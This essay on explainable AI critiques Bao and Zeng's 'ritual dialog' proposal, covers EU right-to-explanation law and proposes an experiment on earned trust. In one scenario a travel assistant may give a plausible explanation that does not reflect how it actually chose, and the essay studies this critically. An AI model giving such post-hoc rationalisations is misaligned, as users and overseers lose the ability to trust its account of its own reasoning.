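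In one example, a health app tells Margaret, a 72-year-old who lives alone, to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what prompted this, and the app lists her fatigue frequency, average blood pressure and a score for taking her medication. The reply is accurate but confuses her, and she does not mention it at her next appointment. In another, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and a tutoring program gives her the same correct explanation each time. She misunderstands which term to isolate, and the explanation does not address this.

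Both failures are partly about content. Margaret needed plainer language, as Mathur and Desai acknowledge, and Kimi needed an explanation of a different mistake. But the systems could have learned this from the conversation. Margaret had been talking to her app for weeks, and Kimi kept repeating her error. A good explainer would have noticed and tried something else, much as co-construction requires.

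Tone is harder to judge. A warmer reply might have encouraged Margaret to speak to her doctor, but it might also make people less willing to challenge a system that is wrong. Mathur and Desai leave the question open. The GPT-4 chat results are a reason for caution, since more natural conversation went together with more overreliance.

Their third scenario concerns faithfulness. David is planning a weekend trip and tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, is on a budget and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination, and he asks why. It answers that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned a child and outdoor activities. David is satisfied and asks nothing more.

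The explanation is relevant, polite and consistent with everything he said. But he cannot tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant chose a popular destination and cited his preferences afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that an explanation that fits the conversation so well may encourage too much trust. An assistant that remembered more of what users said would make this worse, because it would have more details to justify any recommendation.

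David could investigate by making the same request in new conversations without mentioning the child. He would need to repeat this several times, since a language model's answers may vary between runs. If the assistant recommended the same parks as often as before, the child probably made little difference. But as with the deletion test, his preferences could overlap, so he would also have to leave out his other preferences, alone and in combination. Leaving out the budget would be especially informative, because the assistant never mentioned it in its explanation.

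## Explanation as ritual: the proposal and its critics

Few users will repeat a request a dozen times, as David would have to, to find out whether an explanation is true. They may prefer to decide whether they can trust the people who built the system. In *Understanding the dilemma of explainable artificial intelligence*, Bao and Zeng (2024) want to organise XAI around that decision. They argue that the three kinds of understanding XAI has offered users all fall short. They propose a continuing dialogue between makers and users, which would work as a ritual and produce trust.

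### Three kinds of understanding

Contrastive understanding means knowing why a system gave one output and not another. An explanation such as "We would have approved you without the recent move" gives an applicant this understanding. Bao and Zeng see several merits in such explanations. Makers can produce them from the outputs alone, without simplifying the model and risking its accuracy. Users need no technical knowledge and get the one or two causes that people usually want. Makers can also keep confidential data to themselves.

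But contrastive understanding leaves out how the system works in general. Bao and Zeng argue that if two models made the same predictions, contrasting the possible outcomes would not reveal how the models differed internally. Users may also feel obliged to accept that the makers have done their duty, even though the system is still a black box. And because each comparison gives its own correct answer, Bao and Zeng find no standard for preferring one answer to another.

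This last complaint is overstated. The applicant gets different explanations when she compares herself with her sister and with her neighbour, but the lender can check both by rerunning the model, and which one is relevant depends on her question. The complaint about duty is more serious. A lender that tells her to stay at her address leaves her to fix the problem and avoids the question of whether its rule is fair.

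Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, develops a similar worry about governments. Some authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines parents receiving an explanation from such a system that lists what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. They would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question how the changes relate to the risk. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over their lives.

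Functional understanding means knowing what a system is for and whether it does that job. The lender could say that its score predicts who will repay, and report how often past predictions were right. Users can follow this without knowing anything about AI, and it remains true when details of the model change. Bao and Zeng object that a system's purpose does not explain a particular output. A functional explanation describes how the system normally works and leaves out exceptions, and the applicant may be one. The system's makers also choose which function to describe and how much to reveal.

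Transparency understanding means knowing how a system works inside. It respects users' right to know and helps others hold the system's makers accountable. But users want different amounts of detail. Too little leaves room for deception, while full disclosure of code and data can overwhelm people and expose private information. Bao and Zeng also worry that a transparent model looks objective, so people treat it as responsible for decisions a person should answer for. They call such a model a "fictitious duty bearer".

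Each kind of understanding provides something the others lack. In the eight-turn dialogue, the applicant learned what would have changed the decision and then how the two-year rule worked. She could also have asked how often the score was wrong. Bao and Zeng find faults in each kind separately, but those faults do not show that all three together would fail.

### The ritual dialog framework

Bao and Zeng conclude that XAI lacks a framework for trusting dialogue between makers and users, and they propose one called the ritual dialog framework (RDF). In their view, trust involves a vulnerable person who depends on someone else. The loan applicant depends on the lender and on whoever built its scoring model, so she has reason to judge those people as well as the model.

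In the RDF, makers tell users the story of the system: why they built it, why they chose particular training data, what went wrong and how they dealt with it. Users respond, and the two sides keep taking turns for as long as the system changes, because the purpose of the dialogue is to renew the makers' commitment to the users.

Bao and Zeng take the idea of ritual from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu people of what is now Zambia in the 1950s. In his view, a ritual can establish or symbolise a social reality. At a girl's initiation, for instance, Ndembu women gathered around a tree with milky sap. The tree stood for breast milk, the tie between mother and daughter, and the maternal line through which the Ndembu traced descent. The ceremony gave the girl a new standing and reaffirmed ties that everyone already knew about, rather than teaching anyone facts about the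 tree.

The comparison makes sense of the most surprising part of the RDF, that completing the dialogue "takes precedence over understanding". Users come to understand the makers but need not understand the model. They gain a basis for trust and may or may not learn anything new. The co-construction researchers also describe explanation as a social practice, but they want it to lead to understanding of the thing explained.

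Bao and Zeng set four conditions for the dialogue to succeed:

- The makers and users share an aim.
- Both sides are willing to take part and to adjust to each other.
- The makers are able to keep taking part.
- Each side can anticipate what the other will say, and they can expect to meet again.

Suppose a software firm built the lender's model and holds a monthly online meeting for applicants. Its engineers explain that they used ten years of repayment records and spent months filling in the address histories that many records lacked. They counted recent moves because people who had just moved repaid less often. The applicant asks about people who move for work. The engineers admit they had not separated those people from the rest and promise to look into it. When she returns the next month, they report what they found.

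She might reasonably conclude that the engineers are careful and honest, and she would know more about the model than the refusal letter told her. But nobody has looked at her file, so she has not learned about the phone bill or that she can expect approval in ten months. The meetings could still have succeeded by the RDF's standard.

Turner also noticed that Ndembu women described the milk tree as a symbol of unity, while their behaviour around it acted out conflicts between women and men and between mothers and daughters. A ritual can celebrate an aim that its participants only partly share. The loan applicant wants the loan, while the lender wants to avoid bad debts and protect its model. Bao and Zeng make a shared aim a condition of the dialogue, so they assume there is no such conflict, even though it gives the applicant the most reason for distrust.

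### From fear of deception to trust

The case for the RDF rests on five premises:

1. XAI exists to assure users that a system will not harm them, and so to win their trust.
2. None of the three kinds of understanding is enough for this.
3. Users struggle to tell human explanations from machine-made ones, and therefore fear deception.
4. Trust in a system depends partly on trust in its makers.
5. A continuing dialogue shows the makers' goodwill and so builds trust.

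Many XAI researchers would accept that they are trying to win trust, but trust benefits users only if the system deserves it. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was valuable because it gave people reason to trust the classifier less. An applicant who trusted a score based on somebody else's phone bill would be worse off than one who complained. A better aim would be for users to trust good systems and distrust bad ones, and a method that only increases trust can achieve only the first.

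The claim about human and machine explanations comes from Biessmann and Treu, who in 2021 proposed a "Turing test for transparency", in which people judge whether a person or an XAI method produced an explanation. They ran it on a text-classification task, and most participants could not tell the difference, even though the models and explanation methods were basic. Bao and Zeng infer that users need to talk to the makers to relieve their fear of being deceived.

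The experiment doesn't support that step. It tested whether people could tell if an explanation came from a person or a machine, and an explanation from either can be accurate or false. Failing to spot a difference also doesn't mean that people are afraid. They may not have wondered who wrote the explanation until a researcher asked.

The finding is awkward for the RDF. If people cannot tell a machine's explanation from a person's, they may not be able to tell in a chat window whether they are talking to the makers or to a language model imitating them. This is probably harder now than in 2021, because language models have become far more fluent. Makers who wanted the benefits of the ritual without the work could hand it to a chatbot. Users would then need independent proof that a person was present, such as a face-to-face meeting.

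It is more plausible that trust in a system depends on trust in its makers. But trust in paracetamol, Babic and colleagues' example, rests on trials and institutions, not on conversations with the manufacturer. If AI is similar, makers may do more to justify trust by submitting to outside checks than by anything they tell users about themselves.

Bao and Zeng also claim that dialogue builds trust by showing goodwill. Their paper is a philosophical proposal and reports no experiment on this claim. They support it mainly with theories of language processing, in which listeners predict what a speaker will say and revise their expectations as they hear more. These theories may explain how people follow a conversation, but they don't show that following one makes people trust the speaker, let alone that it leads them to trust speakers who deserve it.

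Bao and Zeng also promise more than their framework can deliver. Their abstract says they aim to foster "a thorough Understanding of XAI", and they describe the ritual as continually reaffirming users' right to understand the AI they deal with. Yet they hold that the dialogue can succeed without users understanding the model. They might mean that users would understand XAI as a social practice, including who builds systems and why. That reading is consistent, but it changes what users have a right to understand, so an applicant who asked why she was refused would be told about the people who built the scoring system instead of the reasons for her refusal.

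### What a dishonest maker could do

The maker of a bad system can also hold monthly meetings. Its engineers can tell a moving story about their data, admit to a few small mistakes and thank everyone for coming. They may be sincere, because people can be proud of a system that treats some applicants unfairly. People sometimes accept placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but not the content. A friendly meeting may persuade them more easily than a sentence in an app, because it has much more of that form.

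Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, treat explanations as arguments that shape users' trust, and want designers to explain the benefits of AI as well as how to use it. Rhetoric is a more candid description than ritual of what makers do when they tell their own story. A firm that explains why its product is good for customers is also advertising, and customers usually discount the explanation for that reason. Calling the exchange a ritual might lead them to discount it less.

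Bao and Zeng could reply that a firm proves its commitment by spending time and money. Economists would ask whether the ritual costs a dishonest firm more than an honest one. If the meetings cost either kind of firm 50,000 a year and the extra trust brings in 200,000, both gain 150,000 by holding them. Applicants therefore can't tell from the meetings whether a firm is honest.

The meetings become informative if false statements carry a penalty. Suppose an auditor checks what the engineers say against the model, and a firm caught in a falsehood pays 300,000. If the auditor catches a dishonest firm with probability *p*, its expected gain is

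150,000 − 300,000 × *p*

which is negative whenever *p* is above one half. An honest firm still gains its 150,000, provided the auditor doesn't accuse it wrongly. Only honest firms would then find the ritual worth holding. The figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them: the checks separate honest firms from dishonest ones, and the dialogue alone does not.

Repeated meetings provide a weak check on the firm, which may be the best part of the proposal. A firm that promises in March to study people who move for work has to say something about it in April, in front of people who remember the promise. A single letter doesn't create that pressure. But users can hold the engineers only to claims they can verify, and they could notice a missing report more easily than a false one.

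### Meeting millions of users

Even an honest firm could not talk to everyone. If the lender refused a million people a year and the system's makers spent 20 minutes with each of them, the conversations would take about 333,000 hours, the full working time of more than 200 people. At the same rate, a system with 100 million users would need over 20,000 people. They would have to be the makers themselves, or at least know why the makers made their choices. If the engineers who chose the training data held these conversations full time, they would have no time left to improve the data.

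Public meetings are cheaper, but most users would only watch, and the people who attend may differ from those the system harms. The makers could also let a chatbot answer for them. A chatbot could answer far more users, but it would defeat the purpose, since users would again be asking a machine whether they can trust a machine. It might also increase overreliance, as the GPT-4 chat seemed to do.

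A more workable version would use representatives, perhaps from a consumer organisation, who have time to study the system, know what to ask and can compare one maker with another. Ordinary users would then trust the makers partly because they trust the organisation. This would give up the personal contact that Bao and Zeng value, but the representatives might notice an evasive answer that a worried applicant would miss.

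It is also not obvious who the makers are. One company may have trained the underlying model, another turned it into a credit score, and the lender set the pass mark. Each can describe its own choices and send the applicant to the others for the rest. If the score comes from a large neural network, perhaps none of them knows why it gave her 0.2. They can sincerely explain why they built the network, but that doesn't answer her question.

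### Why giving reasons can matter anyway

The best defence of the RDF is that explanations do more than inform people. Courts and public authorities give reasons for their decisions, and lawyers think the duty to do so is worthwhile even though many people who receive those reasons don't follow every step. A dialogue could likewise have value as a procedure, regardless of what its users learn about the model.

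Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, describe what giving reasons achieves in law. An official who has to state reasons is likely to decide more carefully. Giving reasons to the person affected respects her as someone who can reason, and it supports due process, including her chance to object. Giving reasons also strengthens the legal system's authority by making the system more accountable and legitimate and by guiding people's future conduct.

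Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that these benefits depend on a human decision-maker. A person who must justify a refusal to the applicant in person feels social pressure to get it right. A model does not consider the consequences of its predictions, so attaching an explanation to its output does not make it more careful. They also doubt that a machine-generated explanation shows respect or counts as an explanation in the legal sense. They think XAI serves only the last function well, which is making people trust the system. Without the other functions, it could manipulate people into accepting decisions that don't deserve their trust.

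The RDF partly escapes this criticism because it brings people back into the exchange. Here is how an automated explanation and a ritual dialogue compare on the four functions. The second column follows Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, and the third is a judgement about Bao and Zeng's proposal:

| What giving reasons is meant to do | Automated explanation | Ritual dialogue with the makers |
|---|---|---|
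| Improve decisions | Fails, since a model is not open to social pressure | Could improve the next version of the system |
| Respect the person | Doubtful | Yes, if the makers listen and answer |
| Support due process | Limited | Very little, unless someone can reopen the decision |
| Strengthen authority | Does so very well | Does so very well |

An engineer who knows she will have to publicly defend the rule about recent moves may test it more thoroughly, or drop it. The refused applicant may feel better treated if a person takes her question seriously than if she receives a list of SHAP scores. These are real benefits, and neither requires the applicant to understand the model.

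But the procedures that lawyers admire usually give the person some power. Although a court hearing is highly ritualised, what each side says can change the result, and the loser can appeal. If the applicant's meeting with the engineers could never change the decision to refuse her, it would have the ceremony of a hearing but not the influence over the outcome that makes a hearing worth attending. Bao and Zeng do expect makers to learn from users, but they say this feedback will help makers refine their systems "for easier user acceptance", which is a different goal from making the systems right.

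Pamuk's proposal would keep the useful part of the makers' story. She argues that explanation should move from individual decisions to the whole system and the human choices behind it, which is close to what Bao and Zeng want makers to talk about. But she wants people to use this information to challenge those choices and to hold someone responsible for who gains and who loses. The standards would come from politics, so the makers would not be judging themselves. A meeting could succeed even if it left an audience with that power more distrustful than before.

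### The right to explanation in Europe

European law imposes a formal duty to give explanations that inform. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this requires.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the company had failed to give her meaningful information. When she tried to enforce that decision, a second court had to ask the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet was supposed to do.

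According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision.

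Of the lender's four explanations, the counterfactual about the recent move comes closest to passing this test, although the lender would also have to say that it used the missed payment and the income. The story about debts fails because it describes a procedure the lender never applied, and "You did not meet our criteria" fails because it names no data. The bare list of weights would probably fail as well, even though it is the most faithful of the four. The court therefore asks for both faithfulness and intelligibility and leaves the company to work out how to provide them.

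The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The engineers' monthly meetings would not meet this duty, because they do not cover what the lender did with the applicant's own data. The court also treats communication as a means to understanding, and understanding as a means to a challenge, whereas Bao and Zeng's RDF puts the completed dialogue first in the hope that trust will follow. A lender could hold meetings as well as giving the legal explanation, but not instead of it.

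The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the current text. The system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so it probably matters most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

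The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as the lender. The firm that built the model has no duty to the applicant under this article. That makes sense if she wants to contest a refusal, because the lender, not the developer, can reverse it. It is also another reason to doubt that the makers are the right people for her to meet.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. However, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, had come into force a week earlier. Its final text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to those systems, until 2 December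 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. It leaves Article 86 unchanged. The article therefore seems to apply already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying them do not apply yet.

If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that kept its present model might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were not yet law in late July 2026.

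### Theater and accountability washing

A legal right can become an empty ritual. Edwards and Veale warned in 2017, in a passage that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote, that a right to explanation could be something that "fobs off" people with a remedy of little practical use. Most people refused a €10 contract would have given up long before the Austrian customer, who won a final ruling and still had to go back to court to find out what it entitled her to.

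Some critics call explanations of this kind "explainability theater". The phrase echoes "security theater", which the security expert Bruce Schneier popularized as a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. In AI, it means an explanation that a company provides to look open but that nobody can use to check or change a decision. The charge fits "You did not meet our criteria" well. It would also fit the monthly meetings if the engineers could say whatever they liked and nothing the applicants said could have any effect.

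"Accountability washing" is a related charge about who takes the blame. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a post summarising a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, applies the term to judges who see COMPAS risk scores. A judge who follows a high score can point to a scientific-looking tool if anyone complains, while one who departs from it has to defend a personal opinion and is blamed if the defendant reoffends. A post-hoc explanation such as "prior arrests" makes following the score even safer for the judge by supplying a ready-made justification, but it doesn't necessarily help the judge understand the score.

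This is a theoretical argument built on one case, and it does not measure how often judges behave this way. The mechanism is believable because it needs no bad intentions. It could also operate through the RDF. A lender facing complaints could point out that the makers had met users every month for a year, listened to their concerns and explained their choices. A regulator might then be less inclined to investigate, even if no one had mentioned the faulty rule at the meetings.

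The same meetings could increase accountability if someone kept a record. Suppose the engineers said in March that postcode played no part in the score, and an auditor found in June that it did. The applicants could then use the engineers' public statement against the firm. The post itself recommends readable models and a real opportunity to contest their outputs. A published transcript, a deadline for replies and a person with the authority to correct a file would bring the RDF much closer to providing that opportunity, and would make it less attractive to firms that only want the ceremony.

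### Testing whether trust is earned

An experiment could show whether ritual dialogue leads people to trust the right systems. Researchers would need at least two systems, one sound and one faulty, and would not tell participants which was which. Both systems might recommend which of several imaginary borrowers to fund, with the faulty one penalising borrowers for something irrelevant. Participants would decide how much of their own payment to stake on the system's recommendations. Staking money is a better measure of trust than a rating because participants lose money if they trust a bad recommendation.

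The researchers would divide participants into groups that received:

- a written account of how and why the makers built the system
- the same account from the makers in person, over several weekly meetings with questions
- the same meetings, plus the right to have the system rerun on altered cases

The written account is needed to separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the information. For the test to be fair to Bao and Zeng, the makers should know whether their system is sound, because the RDF depends on users coming to recognise goodwill. The makers of the faulty system should also earn more when participants rely on it, as they would in business. If a single actor read the same script for both systems, participants could not tell honest makers from dishonest ones.

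The important measure is how much more often people rely on the sound system than on the faulty one. These invented results show how average trust can mislead:

| Group | Rely on the sound system | Rely on the faulty system | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written account | 50% | 40% | 45% | 10 points |
| Meetings | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| Meetings and reruns | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |

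In this example, the meetings raise trust by 20 points for both systems, so none of the extra trust is earned, even though the meetings would look like a great success in a satisfaction survey. Adding reruns returns average trust to its starting level but is much better for users, because they now rely on the system that deserves it. If the real results showed that meetings alone widened the gap in trust between the two systems, Bao and Zeng would have good evidence that people can recognise trustworthy makers by talking to them.

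The experiment would need about 1,200 people, 200 for each combination of group and system, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two groups' gaps. It would also need several pairs of makers, so that one engineer's charm could not determine the result. After the last meeting, participants should predict the system's decisions on new cases, to test whether they had gained the thorough understanding promised. The researchers could then tell everyone which system was faulty and ask whether they would attend another meeting with the same makers.
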